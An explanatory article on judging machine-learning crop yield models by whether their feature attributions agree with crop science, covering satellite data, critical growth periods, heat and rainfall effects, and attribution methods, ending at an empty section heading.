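# Agronomic plausibility as a test of crop yield models: when explanations match crop science and when they reveal spurious correlations

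## Yield models, satellite data and the question of what a model relies on

Crop yield is the weight of crop harvested from a given area of land, usually measured in tonnes per hectare (t/ha). A yield model predicts it from satellite images, weather records, soil maps and terrain, often before the harvest. Process-based crop models use equations for photosynthesis, water use and plant development, so anyone who reads the equations can see what drives the result. Machine-learning models instead use a very flexible formula fitted to past harvests, and nobody can tell from reading it why it predicts 7 t/ha for one field and 5 for the next. Explanation methods try to show why by scoring how much each input moved a prediction. Agronomic plausibility is the agreement between those scores and what is known in crop science about which factors affect yield, when in the season, and in which direction.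 Researchers check it to judge whether a model has learned how crops grow or has learned spurious correlations in its data.

### From harvest records and satellite images to tonnes per hectare

Yield data come at different scales. A modern combine harvester can map yield within a field by weighing grain and logging its position as it cuts. Najjar, Miranda and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability of Sub-Field Level Crop Yield Prediction using Remote Sensing*, collected such maps on a 10-metre grid for 1,061 fields of soybean, wheat and rapeseed in Argentina, Uruguay and Germany. Harvester maps contain errors, so the team first removed values above 15 t/ha and then statistical outliers.

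Most places have no such maps, only averages for a county or district. In *AgroBench*, Singh, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) built a public dataset from the county yields that the United States Department of Agriculture publishes for corn, soybeans, wheat, cotton and sorghum. They selected up to 300 pixels of the crop in each county and year and labelled each with the county's yield, so the best and worst fields in a county have the same label. A model trained on these labels can learn why yields differ between counties and years, but it gets no direct information about why they differ between neighbouring fields.

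The images in both datasets come from Sentinel-2, a European satellite mission that began in June 2015. According to the European Space Agency (ESA), its camera has 13 spectral bands, each of which records how much sunlight the ground reflects in one range of wavelengths. *Sentinel-2 for Crop Yield Estimation* (Narimani, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026), a review of 301 papers, gives the resolution as 10 to 20 metres for the bands that matter to crops and the interval between passes as two to five days at mid-latitudes. Clouds block some observations, and about 12% of the Sentinel-2 observations in AgroBench are missing.

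Green leaves absorb most red light and reflect most near-infrared light, which the eye cannot see. A vegetation index turns that contrast into one number. The best known is the normalized difference vegetation index:

NDVI = (near-infrared − red) / (near-infrared + red)

A dense wheat canopy that reflects 45% of the near-infrared and 5% of the red has an NDVI of 0.8. Bare soil that reflects 25% of the near-infrared and 20% of the red has an NDVI of about 0.1. The index flattens out once the canopy is thick, so a good crop and an excellent one can have similar values. Narimani and colleagues report that this is less of a problem with the "red edge" bands, which lie between red and near-infrared and respond strongly to chlorophyll and nitrogen. All these bands record the state of the canopy rather than the amount of grain, so the model has to infer the yield from the canopy.

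For each 10-metre pixel, Najjar and colleagues made a table with one row per band and one column per month, from seeding to harvest. In some runs they added monthly weather totals, and they copied soil and terrain values, which do not change, into every column. A long short-term memory network, a neural network that processes a sequence step by step while keeping a running summary, then used the columns to predict the pixel's yield in t/ha. Training adjusted the network to reduce the difference between this prediction and the yield the harvester recorded. Singh and colleagues divided April to October into 15 two-week steps, put all the measurements in one long row, and used simpler models such as a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees. In both studies, each input, such as July rainfall or near-infrared reflectance in March, is called a feature.

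### What accuracy leaves open

The usual measure of accuracy is R², the share of the variation in yield that a model explains:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean yield)

If three fields yielded 2, 4 and 6 t/ha and a model predicts 3, 4 and 5, its squared errors add up to 2 and the squared deviations from the mean add up to 8, so R² is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. Predicting the mean of 4 t/ha for all three fields gives an R² of 0, and predicting 6, 4 and 2 gives −3. With the full series of satellite bands, Najjar and colleagues reached an R² of 0.76 for field averages of Argentine soybean and 0.55 for German wheat. For single pixels, where the model must also capture differences inside a field, the values fell to 0.64 and 0.35.

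A model can reproduce the harvests it trained on without having learned much, so researchers use cross-validation, in which they repeatedly train on part of the data and test on the rest, holding out a different part each time. A cooperative with eight years of records could train on seven, predict the eighth, and repeat until it has predicted every year. Singh and colleagues held out whole years in this way and reached an R² of 0.58 at best. This figure appears to pool all five crops, and since corn yields far more than soybeans, part of it may come just from telling the crops apart. Najjar and colleagues instead split their data by field, which kept all pixels of one field together but allowed a model to be tested on a field after training on others from the same farm.

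That detail matters because a good score can have different sources. The model may have learned crop biology that agronomists already know. It may have found a real pattern that they have not described, a possibility that Najjar and colleagues take seriously. Or it may depend on a spurious correlation, an association that helps prediction in the training data but does not hold in other years or places. Suppose the best-managed of six farms is also the highest. Elevation then predicts yield, even for held-out fields on those six farms, but it fails on a seventh farm with thin soil on a hilltop. R² on familiar farms rises in all three cases, so it cannot be used to tell them apart.

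The inputs to a yield model can also be divided into drivers and symptoms. A driver changes yield, as heat during flowering does by reducing the number of grains in wheat. A symptom, such as a green canopy in May, reflects the state of the crop and can predict yield without causing it. A model can reasonably rely on symptoms, and one fed mainly on satellite images largely has to, but a symptom does not always match yield. *Implementation of Yield Estimation System based on Technology (YES-TECH) in Madhya Pradesh* (Mahaur and Khurana, 2026), a field study for the Centre for Science and Environment in Delhi, includes accounts from farmers and an extension officer of soybean that looked lush and ready for harvest but had no beans in the pods. A model that equates green with yield would greatly overestimate the yield of such a field.

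Most researchers use feature attribution to find out which features a model uses. Höhl, Obadic and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the Black-Box*, describe it as estimating the importance of each input from the trained model. Some methods inspect the model's internals, and others change the inputs and measure how the output changes. A local attribution explains one prediction, for example that July rainfall added 0.4 t/ha to the forecast for one field. A global attribution covers the whole dataset, often by averaging local ones. Both kinds of attribution describe how the model uses its inputs, not how the crop responds to them. *An Input-Frugal Deep Learning Framework for Weather-Driven National Crop-Yield Forecasting* (2026), a study of Brazilian soybean, therefore warns against reading its own attributions as causes of yield.

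### Plausible explanations and faithful ones

When the attributions for a wheat model highlight the weeks around flowering, an agronomist will probably approve. That approval can mean that the explanation looks right or that it correctly describes what the model computes, and people often confuse the two. The standard source for the distinction is Jacovi and Goldberg's (2020) opinion piece on language-processing systems, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They use plausibility for how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness for how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. They credit earlier authors with the terms but complain that the field kept confusing them. Agronomic plausibility is a stricter form of plausibility that judges an explanation against crop science instead of by general impression.

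Either property can occur without the other. In the table, the hypothetical wheat model relies on either rain around flowering or elevation, which only identifies the farm.

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Plausible** | Attributions point to rain around flowering, and the model does rely on it. This is evidence of known agronomy. | Attributions point to rain around flowering, but the model relies on elevation. The user is falsely reassured. |
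| **Implausible** | Attributions point to elevation, and the model does rely on it. The cause may be a spurious correlation or an undescribed pattern. | Attributions point to elevation, but the model relies on rain. A sound model comes under suspicion. |

Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend and assumes that the accompanying explanation shows how the model actually reached it. An insurer or a ministry that approves a yield model because its attributions look sensible is in a similar position.

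They also conclude that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness, because people who need an explanation do not know how the model works and can only judge whether the explanation sounds right. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users make better decisions because the better-looking explanations accompany correct answers, but the highlighting has nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. Even an agronomist's approval therefore cannot show that an attribution method works for a yield model, and the method has to be tested separately on the model itself.

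*Illusion of Explainability* (Tahiliani, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) shows that an explanation can look plausible without reflecting what a model relies on. The team trained a network to recognise crop types, not yields, from Sentinel-2 satellite series of French farmland, and ranked ten bands by importance with three attribution methods. All three methods placed their top five bands in the red, red-edge, near-infrared and shortwave-infrared regions, where remote-sensing specialists would expect them. The team then set the bands to zero one by one, most important first, and tracked the model's confidence in the correct crop. If a ranking is faithful, confidence should fall early, leaving a small area under the curve. The area was 0.074 for the ranking from Shapley sampling and 0.245 for a random order. GradientSHAP did slightly worse than random, at 0.260, although its top bands were just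 as plausible. When the team used average or borrowed values instead of zeros, GradientSHAP beat the random order but still did worse than the other two methods.

So the verdict depended partly on how one removes a band, which is a general problem in measuring faithfulness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reconstructs eight measures and argues that they differ on choices the concept itself leaves open. Jacovi and Goldberg had already proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies the model and so must lose something.

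Even the top left cell of the table, an accurate model with a faithful explanation, has a limit. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, point out that accuracy measures how well predictions match outcomes and faithfulness measures how well an explanation matches the model, but neither shows whether the model works the way the phenomenon does. A faithful explanation of an accurate yield model can suggest a hypothesis about wheat, but support for it has to come from elsewhere, such as field trials or established crop physiology.

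### Who depends on the forecast

Farmers can use yield predictions to decide on water, fertiliser and pesticides, and insurers can use them to price policies or check claims. Governments and relief agencies need early warning of where food will run short. Some places already settle insurance claims on yield estimates alone. Madhya Pradesh, in central India, began doing so in 2023 for soybean, paddy and wheat under the national crop insurance scheme. Its technology-based estimates replaced crop-cutting experiments, in which officials harvest and weigh small plots in randomly chosen fields. Mahaur and Khurana list a machine-learning model for the monsoon season, when soybean and paddy grow.

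The payout formula magnifies errors in the yield estimate. The payment is the sum insured multiplied by the percentage by which the season's yield falls below a threshold based on past years. In a worked example from the study, the threshold is 999 kg/ha, the yield 750 kg/ha and the sum insured 42,000 rupees per hectare, so the payment is about 10,470 rupees. If the model had estimated 900 kg/ha, 20% too much, the payment would have been about 4,160 rupees, or 60% less. Remote-sensing staff at the insurers told the researchers that there was room for an error of 20 to 30%.

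Large soybean growers in three districts complained of low payouts. Mahaur and Khurana mostly blame the old yield records rather than the technology. They say influential farmers had got officials to understate harvests, which raised claims at the time but lowered the threshold for payouts in later years. But the machine-learning models were trained on the same records, so a model could score well against them by reproducing the distortion.

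The best-documented case of a wrong estimate comes from Malawi, though the model there used rules about rainfall and crop water needs, not machine learning. The government bought drought insurance for the 2015/16 season from African Risk Capacity, an insurer linked to the African Union, for a premium of $4.7 million. Drought followed, and in May 2016 an official assessment found that 6.5 million people needed food aid. The insurer's model estimated that 20,594 people were affected, and no payout followed. *The wrong model for resilience* (Reeves, 2017), a report for the charity ActionAid, is the source of these figures. ActionAid campaigns against this kind of insurance, and VOA reported that the insurer rejected the report's findings.

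The two sides agree on the central error. African Risk Capacity (2016) stated that the model had performed as expected given its settings, and that the satellite rainfall matched Malawi's own gauges. But the settings assumed maize that takes 120 to 140 days to mature, and many farmers had switched to a 90-day type, for which that season's rain fell at the wrong times. Correcting the crop raised the modelled number to about two million and triggered a payment of about $8.1 million. According to Reeves, the money arrived in January 2017, eight months after the government had expected to need it. An interim analysis by the insurer suggested that its staff may have concentrated on matching the model to past droughts and missed what farmers were now growing. Household surveys revealed the mistake by asking farmers which maize they had planted.

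## Writing down what crop science expects

The Malawi drought model failed over a detail, the number of days maize takes to mature. Judging a yield model against crop science requires that kind of detail. "Rain is good for maize" is too vague a test, because a model can rely on rain in almost any month and still agree with it. A usable expectation specifies a variable, the growth stage at which it acts, the sign, shape and rough size of its effect, and the region where the evidence holds. For US maize, one expectation might be that between March and August, yield rises gently with temperature up to 29 °C and falls steeply above it, so that a full day at 40 °C instead of 29 °C reduces yield by about 7%. A model could fail this test by predicting higher yields for hotter Julys, or by predicting a loss of 40% from that one day instead of 7%.

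Growth stages work better than months, because the same crop can flower weeks earlier in a warm year. Agronomists usually code them on the BBCH scale, whose ten principal stages run from 0 (germination) to 9 (senescence). In wheat, stage 2 is tillering (when the plant forms side shoots), stage 3 is stem elongation and stage 6 is flowering. Agronomists also measure time in degree days. In the simplest version, these are the running sum of daily mean temperatures, so twenty days at 15 °C make 300 degree days.

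### How a crop makes grain

Grain yield is the product of two quantities:

yield = grains per square metre × average weight of a grain

A wheat crop with 17,000 grains per square metre weighing 40 mg each yields 680 g per square metre, or 6.8 t/ha. *Wheat yield is not causally related to the duration of the growing season* (Slafer, Savin and Sadras, 2023) calls grain number the "coarse" regulator of yield and grain weight the "fine" one. Either can account for a difference of 5 to 10% between two crops, but a doubling of yield has to come from more grains. Most of weather's effect on wheat yield therefore occurs while the crop is setting its grain number.

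Another way to break yield down starts from sunlight:

yield = intercepted light × conversion efficiency × harvest index

The harvest index is the share of the crop's total dry weight (its biomass) that ends up as grain. Monteith's *Climate and the efficiency of crop production in Britain* (1977) is the classic source for the first two terms. It found that the growth of barley, potatoes, sugar beet and apples closely followed the light they intercepted. They formed about 1.4 g of carbohydrate per megajoule of solar energy, an efficiency of 2.4%. At that rate, a cereal that intercepts 1,200 megajoules per square metre over the season produces 1,680 g of biomass per square metre, and with a harvest index of 0.45 it yields about 7.6 t/ha.

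This equation suits satellite data, since images show how much leaf there is to intercept light. But it gives a week of growth in winter the same value as a week of growth at flowering, which Slafer and colleagues dispute. In one trial they describe, wheat received 180 kg of nitrogen per hectare either at sowing or at the start of stem elongation. Late fertiliser reduced total biomass by 17%, from about 18 to 15 t/ha. With the harvest index held constant, yield should have fallen from 7.1 to 5.9 t/ha, but it fell only to 6.7. The grains weighed about 39 mg in both crops, so the yield loss came from having 6% fewer grains. In another trial, a wheat crop grazed by sheep for 30 days early in the season also ended with 17% less biomass, but its yield did not fall.

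A thin wheat canopy in winter should matter little in itself, unless the crop is so late or so sparse that it still has too few leaves when stem elongation begins.

The same argument excludes an expectation that many agronomists would have written down, that longer growing seasons cause higher wheat yields. The two often occur together across regions, and Slafer and colleagues report from their experience of scientific meetings that agronomists, breeders and modellers assume the link is causal. But wheat in southern Chile, which takes about five months from sowing to maturity, can yield as much as British winter wheat, which takes about ten. A model that relies on season length would look plausible to many crop scientists but might fail in Chile.

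### When each crop is most vulnerable

The critical period is the part of the season in which stress reduces final yield most. Researchers locate it by stressing a crop briefly, often with shade, and comparing its yield with that of an unstressed crop. They repeat this for successive parts of the season. *Matching canola variety with environment and management* (2023), a guide from Australia's Grains Research and Development Corporation (GRDC), explains why yield plotted against the timing of the stress usually traces a U. Plants can compensate for early stress, for example by growing new shoots or flowers, but they lose that ability as the season goes on.

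The standard wheat experiments are in Fischer's *Number of kernels in wheat crops and the influence of solar radiation and temperature* (1985), which used short spring varieties in Mexico and Australia and varied light and temperature independently. Based on these experiments, Slafer and colleagues place the critical period between the start of stem elongation and 7 to 10 days after flowering. Shade during this period can greatly reduce yield. *Photosynthetic base of reduced grain yield by shading stress* describes two varieties shaded for one to seven days early in their reproductive development. In the sensitive variety, blocking 60% of the light reduced yield by 14 to 47%, and blocking 90% reduced it by 21 to 79%. According to *Shade tolerance in wheat is related to photosynthetic limitation*, shade after flowering reduces yield less and mainly makes the grains lighter.

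Maize is most sensitive around flowering. Some hybrids cope better with crowding than others, and *Differential Maize Yield Hybrid Responses to Stand Density* links those differences to how well each hybrid tolerates reduced light during that period.

Soybean sets its seed number later in its development. *Critical period for seed number determination in soybean* (Monzon, Cafaro la Menza and colleagues, 2021) combined field experiments with a review of trials that stressed the crop at particular stages. Both indicated that seed number is set between R3, when pods first appear, and R6, when green seeds fill them. The dry matter the crop gained in that phase explained about 70% of the variation in seed number.

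Rapeseed, grown as canola in Australia and North America, also becomes most vulnerable after flowering starts. NSW DPI's *Determining critical growth periods of canola* (2016) reports a shading trial at Wagga Wagga, New South Wales, that put the critical period at about 100 to 400 degree days after half the plants had an open flower. At a mean temperature of 15 °C, that is about one to four weeks after that point. Stress before or after flowering had very little effect. GRDC puts the centre of the critical period at about 300 degree days, a few days later than the middle of the Wagga Wagga range.

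"Stress around flowering" is too imprecise to use for every crop. Carrera, Savin and Slafer (2023), in *Critical period for yield determination across grain crops*, found that the critical period ranges from mainly before flowering to well after it. Its timing is much more consistent across crops when measured from the end of grain abortion, the phase in which plants discard grains they cannot fill. That date is harder to observe than flowering, so a benchmark for yield models will usually need a separate window for each crop.

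### Heat, dry air and too much water

The best-known numbers on heat come from Schlenker and Roberts (2009), *Nonlinear temperature effects indicate severe damages to U.S. crop yields*, which matched county yields from 1950 to 2005 with estimates of how long the crops had spent at each degree of temperature. Yield rose with temperature up to 29 °C for maize, 30 °C for soybean and 32 °C for cotton, then fell much faster than it had risen. Monthly averages would have hidden this effect, because a mild day and a day with a cold night and a scorching afternoon can have the same mean. The 7% loss for maize refers to a total of 24 hours at 40 °C instead of 29 °C, which could be spread over six afternoons of four hours each.

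Comparing a county with itself in different years gave the same curve as comparing warm counties with cool ones, which makes it harder to attribute the result to soil or local farming habits. The threshold also did not change between 1950–1977 and 1978–2005, although average yields roughly doubled.

Other crops have different temperature limits. *The effect of temperature on kernel development in cereals* (1978) found the heaviest wheat grains at 15 °C by day and 10 °C by night, and the heaviest sorghum grains at 27 °C by day and 22 °C by night. According to Field Crop News, temperatures above 28 °C during pollination cause winter canola in Ontario to drop flowers.

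Hot weather is usually also dry, and dry air harms a crop separately by drawing water out of its leaves. Researchers measure this pull as the vapour pressure deficit, the gap between the moisture in the air and the most it could hold. Sweet, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *A data-driven method for identifying climate drivers of agricultural yield failure*, searched daily weather records for the conditions that best predicted very poor maize harvests in 551 mainly rainfed US counties. Their method selected four variables: rain from a month before planting to two months after it, the number of very hot days from the second month onwards, and two measures of vapour pressure deficit, one of which counted days of extremely dry air from about two to four months after planting. A simple model using these four closely tracked the share of counties with failed harvests in the test years, including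 the drought year of 2012. But the team cautions that heat and dry air are so closely correlated that their effects are hard to separate.

Too much water also lowers yield. Schlenker and Roberts found that yield follows an inverted U as March to August rainfall increases, peaking at 635 mm for maize and 691 mm for soybean. A seasonal total misses much of the damage because waterlogging depends on when the soil is saturated and for how long. Sandoval, Cirilo and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Periods for Waterlogging Effects on Yield and Grain Components in Sunflower, Soybean and Sorghum*, stress that crops differ in this respect. *Identifying the Numerical Components Affecting Soybean (Glycine max) Yield Under Waterlogging* compared six soybean types under ten days of saturated soil, at the onset of flowering and again during grain filling. The four-variable maize model of Sweet and colleagues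 missed the harm from the heavy rains of 1993, possibly because none of its inputs measured soil moisture.

### From drivers to satellite bands

Crop physiology describes what drives crop growth, but a satellite mostly records the effects on the canopy, so each expectation has to be restated in terms of reflected light. Expectations about leaf area apply to near-infrared reflectance, and those about nitrogen apply to the red-edge bands. Water in leaves absorbs shortwave infrared light, so a canopy reflects more of it as it dries out. Rapeseed fields turn yellow at flowering because the petals reflect green and red light.

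The yellow of a crop in flower could indicate either higher or lower yield. Many flowers can mean many pods, but a dense layer of petals also keeps light from the leaves below. Najjar and colleagues cite a figure of 60 to 65% for the share of incoming radiation that the flowers reflect or absorb. Unless local trials have established the direction of the effect, a benchmark should specify when yellow should affect predicted yield, but not whether it should raise or lower it.

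Weather and image features can also become important at different times. If drought strikes maize in July, a weather feature should gain importance in July, but the canopy may not turn brown until August, so the images may become informative later. An agronomist who expects both to matter most in the same weeks would wrongly reject a sound model.

Some important drivers of yield leave little trace in the images. Heat or cold during pollen formation can make flowers sterile while the leaves stay green. The soybean in Madhya Pradesh likewise had a lush canopy but empty pods. A cloudy fortnight before flowering reduces the number of grains in wheat, but the clouds also hide the field from Sentinel-2. A model can learn about these effects only from weather data or indirect signs, so a model without weather inputs shouldn't be expected to show them clearly. Early grazing, by contrast, greatly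 changes the images but has almost no effect on yield.

The table lists ten expectations for wheat and maize. Where the evidence gives no effect size, a model can be tested only on the sign and shape of the effect.

| Variable and growth stage | Sign and shape | Rough size | Evidence | Trace in images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wheat:** sunlight, from stem elongation to 7–10 days after flowering | Positive; much weaker outside this window | 14–47% loss under 60% shade in a sensitive variety | Trials in Mexico and Australia; *Photosynthetic base of reduced grain yield by shading stress* | Weak, and clouds hide the field |
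| **Wheat:** leaf area before stem elongation | Close to zero if the canopy recovers | No yield loss with 17% less final biomass | Grazing trial in Slafer and colleagues | Strong, near-infrared |
| **Wheat:** nitrogen at sowing instead of at stem elongation | Zero or slightly positive | 0.4 t/ha in a 7 t/ha crop | Field trial in Slafer and colleagues | Strong early on, red edge |
| **Wheat:** temperature during grain filling | Negative above about 15 °C by day and 10 °C by night | Small next to effects on grain number | *The effect of temperature on kernel development in cereals* | Canopy yellows sooner |
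| **Wheat:** length of the growing season | No effect of its own, despite a correlation across regions | Five months can match ten | Chile and Britain, in Slafer and colleagues | Strong |
| **Maize:** hours above 29 °C, March to August | Negative and steep | About 7% for 24 hours at 40 °C instead of 29 °C | US counties, Schlenker and Roberts | Partial, with a delay |
| **Maize:** temperature up to 29 °C, March to August | Positive and gentle | Less per degree than the loss above 29 °C | US counties, Schlenker and Roberts | Faster canopy growth |
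| **Maize:** total rain, March to August | Inverted U | Peak at 635 mm | US counties, Schlenker and Roberts | Partial, shortwave infrared |
| **Maize:** heat above 29 °C combined with June and July rain | More rain makes the heat less harmful | No single figure | US counties, Schlenker and Roberts | Greener canopy in wet years |
| **Maize:** days of very dry air, two to four months after planting | Negative | Hard to separate from heat | Mainly rainfed US counties, Sweet and colleagues | Partial, shortwave infrared |

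### How much a match is worth

An expectation can be correct and still be a poor test. Suppose a ministry has a new wheat model and thinks it equally likely that the model is sound, meaning that it has learned how wheat grows, or unsound. The odds are 1 to 1. Bayes' rule gives the odds after the model matches an expectation:

odds after a match = odds before × P(match if sound) / P(match if unsound)

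If a sound model matches expectations with probability 0.9 and an unsound one with probability 0.7, a match multiplies the odds that the model is sound by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3. That raises the probability that it is sound from 50% to only 56%. If an unsound model matches with a probability of only 0.1, a match multiplies the odds by nine and raises the probability from 50% to 90%. The match is stronger evidence in the second case because an unsound model is less likely to produce it.

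A loose benchmark can produce a figure like 0.7. Suppose the ministry's agronomists would accept any of seven of the ten BBCH stages as the most important one for wheat. A model whose highest score falls on a random stage would then pass seven times out of ten, compared with one time in ten if they accepted only one stage. Many real unsound models will give their highest scores to mid-season stages rather than random ones, simply because images from those months differ most between good and bad farms, so their chance of passing may be even higher.

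This is a serious problem for crop yield, because nearly every part of the season has some documented link to it. Najjar and colleagues found support in the literature for high importance at tillering, shoot development, heading and flowering in wheat. Each satellite band was also important in at least one of their experiments. Sweet and colleagues acknowledge that, in their own work on maize, so many kinds of weather affect yield at so many times that hardly any driver can be called implausible.

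Failing a loose expectation is stronger evidence about a model than meeting it, so loose expectations can help screen out bad models but do little to certify good ones. If a sound model matches the expectation with probability 0.9 and an unsound one with probability 0.7, a mismatch has a probability of 0.1 for the sound model and 0.3 for the unsound one. A mismatch therefore lowers the probability that the model is sound from 50% to 25%, while a match raises it by only six points.

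Adding more expectations helps less than it seems to, because the matches are often not independent. Hot days, dry air and low rainfall tend to come together, so a model that has picked up any one of them will probably match the expectations for the others. Matches on heat and on dry air are therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to two. Ten independent matches that each multiply the odds by 1.3 would raise a 50% probability to more than 90%, but ten overlapping matches would raise it by less.

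Expectations are more useful if an unsound model would probably fail to meet them. The grazing result is a good example, because a model that simply equates green with yield will lower its forecast when sheep strip the canopy in winter and keep it low even if the crop recovers before stem elongation. The effect of rain on heat damage is also a demanding test, since a model has to get the combination right as well as each variable. Specifying numbers helps too, because many models will show that heat is bad for maize, but fewer will put the loss for a day at 40 °C near 7%.

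Some sound models will also fail demanding expectations. A thin winter canopy may be a sign of poor soil, and a model without soil data could reasonably use it as one. If this lowers a sound model's chance of matching to 0.6 while an unsound model's chance stays at 0.1, a match still raises the probability that a model is sound from 50% to 86%. All these probabilities are guesses until someone measures how often models with known faults pass, which is one reason to run the test on simulated yields.

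### Where the benchmark can be wrong

A mismatch can also mean that the benchmark is out of date or comes from the wrong place. Varieties differ widely in how they respond to the same stress. In the wheat shading experiment, blocking 90% of the light for seven days reduced grain number by 73% in the sensitive variety and by 33% in the tolerant one. This shade was much heavier than in ordinary cloudy weather, so the figures are safer as evidence of when shade affects the crop and in which direction than as a forecast of losses in a farmer's field.

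The canola results come from Australia, where farmers mostly grow spring types, and may not apply to winter rapeseed in Germany. Winter rapeseed stays juvenile until it has been through enough cold, which GRDC puts at about 13 days averaging 2 °C or 52 days at 12 °C. Counting degree days from the start of flowering removes some of the difference in calendar timing, but it does not prove that the German crop has the same critical period. The evidence for a benchmark should come from the region and crop type that the model covers. Where it does not, a mismatch between the model's explanation and the benchmark should count for less.

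Specialists also disagree about the physiology. Fischer, Gonzalez and Miralles (2024), in *Breeding for increased grains/m2 in wheat crops through targeting critical period duration*, define the wheat critical period as only the time from the emergence of the last leaf to the first flowering. A model that relies on the start of stem elongation would match the wider definition but not this one. In soybean, Cerrudo and Naeve (2024), in *Redefining soybean critical period for yield determination*, object that research has concentrated on seed number and neglected seed weight. Cerrudo also co-wrote the R3 to R6 study. Where such disputes are open, the benchmark can list both versions, as long as its authors do so before they see the model's attributions, because afterwards they can nearly always find a definition that fits.

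Even well-established physiological effects may not show up at the scale of the data. Short heatwaves harm maize more during its reproductive stages than before them, so July, when US maize flowers, should stand out. Schlenker and Roberts tested this by giving July its own temperature response. The difference from the other months was statistically significant, but R² rose only from 0.7654 to 0.7698. Counties contain many fields with different planting dates, which may blur the effect. A crop physiologist might consider a county model less plausible if it spreads the importance of heat across the whole summer, but such a model is consistent with these data.

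Irrigation can change the expected response to weather, because it reduces heat damage to maize and makes rainfall less important. In the same US data, rain had no statistically significant effect on cotton, 58% of which was irrigated. Leaving rain out may be right in a cotton model but would be wrong in a model of rainfed maize in the next county. A benchmark that does not separate irrigated from rainfed fields will test models against an average heat response that fits neither.

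## Extracting an explanation and checking that it describes the model

Once the expectations are written down, the next step is to compute attributions for the trained model. The choice of method matters because two methods can give very different attributions for the same model.

Suppose a maize model has two features, July rain and peak greenness (the season's highest NDVI), and predicts 7.6 t/ha for a field where both were high. Most attribution methods calculate a feature's contribution by removing it. Since few models can run with an input missing, they replace it with a baseline, here the average across all fields. The table gives the prediction for this field, in t/ha, for each combination of actual and baseline values.

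| | Greenness at baseline | Real greenness |
|---|---|---|
| **Rain at baseline** | 6.0 | 7.4 |
| **Real rain** | 6.8 | 7.6 |

With both features at their baselines the prediction is 6.0 t/ha, which leaves a difference of 1.6 t/ha to explain.

### Removing one feature at a time

Occlusion sets one feature to its baseline and records how much the prediction changes:

occlusion score = prediction with all real values − prediction with one feature at its baseline

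Rain scores 7.6 − 7.4 = 0.2 t/ha and greenness 7.6 − 6.8 = 0.8 t/ha. Together they account for only 1.0 of the 1.6 t/ha. The two features overlap in this model, so when one is missing, the other partly compensates.

Permutation importance covers a whole dataset and also needs the recorded yields. The analyst shuffles one feature among the test fields, so that each field gets another field's July rain, and measures how much worse the predictions become:

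permutation importance = error after shuffling − error before shuffling

If the average error grows from 0.6 to 0.9 t/ha, July rain has an importance of 0.3 t/ha. Some studies, such as *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019), instead use the ratio of the two errors, which is 1.5 here. Either version can show that the model relies on July rain, but not whether more rain raises or lowers the predicted yield.

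Redundant inputs also distort this score. If a dataset contains two identical copies of July rain, a model that uses one copy and a model that gives each copy half the weight make the same predictions. Shuffling either copy in the second model changes its predictions half as much as shuffling the single copy in the first, so each copy's importance, measured by the increase in squared error, is only a quarter as large. An agronomist might wrongly conclude that the second model makes little use of rain.

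### Dividing the whole difference among the features

Shapley values, which come from game theory, deal with overlap by adding the features in every possible order:

Shapley value of a feature = average over all orders of (prediction after adding it − prediction before adding it)

Adding rain first raises the prediction from 6.0 to 6.8 t/ha, a gain of 0.8, while adding it after greenness raises the prediction from 7.4 to 7.6, a gain of 0.2. Rain's Shapley value is the average of these gains, 0.5 t/ha. Greenness adds 1.4 when it comes first and 0.8 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 1.1 t/ha. The two values add up to exactly the total rise of 1.6 t/ha, a property known as completeness. Ten features have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so in practice software averages over a random sample of them, a technique called Shapley sampling.

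Integrated gradients also divides up the whole difference, but it moves all features together from the baseline to their real values in small steps. At each step it measures the slope for each feature, meaning how fast the prediction would change if only that feature changed:

integrated gradient of feature j = (xⱼ − bⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xⱼ dα

Here f is the model, x the field's real inputs, b the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the field. A simple formula that fits the table is 6.0 + 0.8r + 1.4g − 0.6rg, where rain r and greenness g both run from 0 to 1. Along the path, the slope for rain falls steadily from 0.8 to 0.2 and averages 0.5, while the slope for greenness falls steadily from 1.4 to 0.8 and averages 1.1. Both scores equal the Shapley values because the formula is simple, but the two methods can disagree for other models. Integrated gradients also needs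 a model with usable slopes, such as a neural network. A random forest's predictions change in jumps, with a slope of zero between them.

### Following attention through a transformer

Attention rollout works only for transformers, neural networks in which every time step can draw information from all the others. In each layer, an attention matrix lists the share that each step takes from every step, and the shares in a row add up to 1. An extra position, the regression token, collects the information from which the network computes the yield. Rollout multiplies the matrices of successive layers and reads off the token's row:

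rollout = A(last layer) × … × A(layer 2) × A(layer 1)

Suppose the token takes 70% from the June position and 30% from the July position. In the layer before, the June position took 60% from the June image and 40% from the July image, and the July position took 10% from the June image and 90% from the July image. The June image then counts for 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45 and the July image for 0.55. The July image has more weight overall, even though the last layer gave more weight to the June position.

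Rollout scores are shares without a sign, so they can be used to test when a model draws on the weather but not whether heat lowers the predicted yield. They also rest on the assumption that attention reflects influence, but a network can attend strongly to a time step and then give its content little weight in later calculations.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
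| Occlusion | Model, one field, baseline | Change in t/ha, with sign | No other feature can stand in for the missing one |
| Permutation importance | Model, test fields and their yields | Increase in error, no sign | Fields with shuffled values are realistic |
| Shapley values | Model, one field, baseline | Share of the difference in t/ha, with sign | Every mix of real and baseline values is meaningful |
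| Integrated gradients | Model with slopes, one field, baseline | Share of the difference in t/ha, with sign | The path from the baseline passes through realistic inputs |
| Attention rollout | Attention matrices for one field | Share per time step, no sign | Attention reflects influence on the prediction |

### Correlated inputs and the choice of baseline

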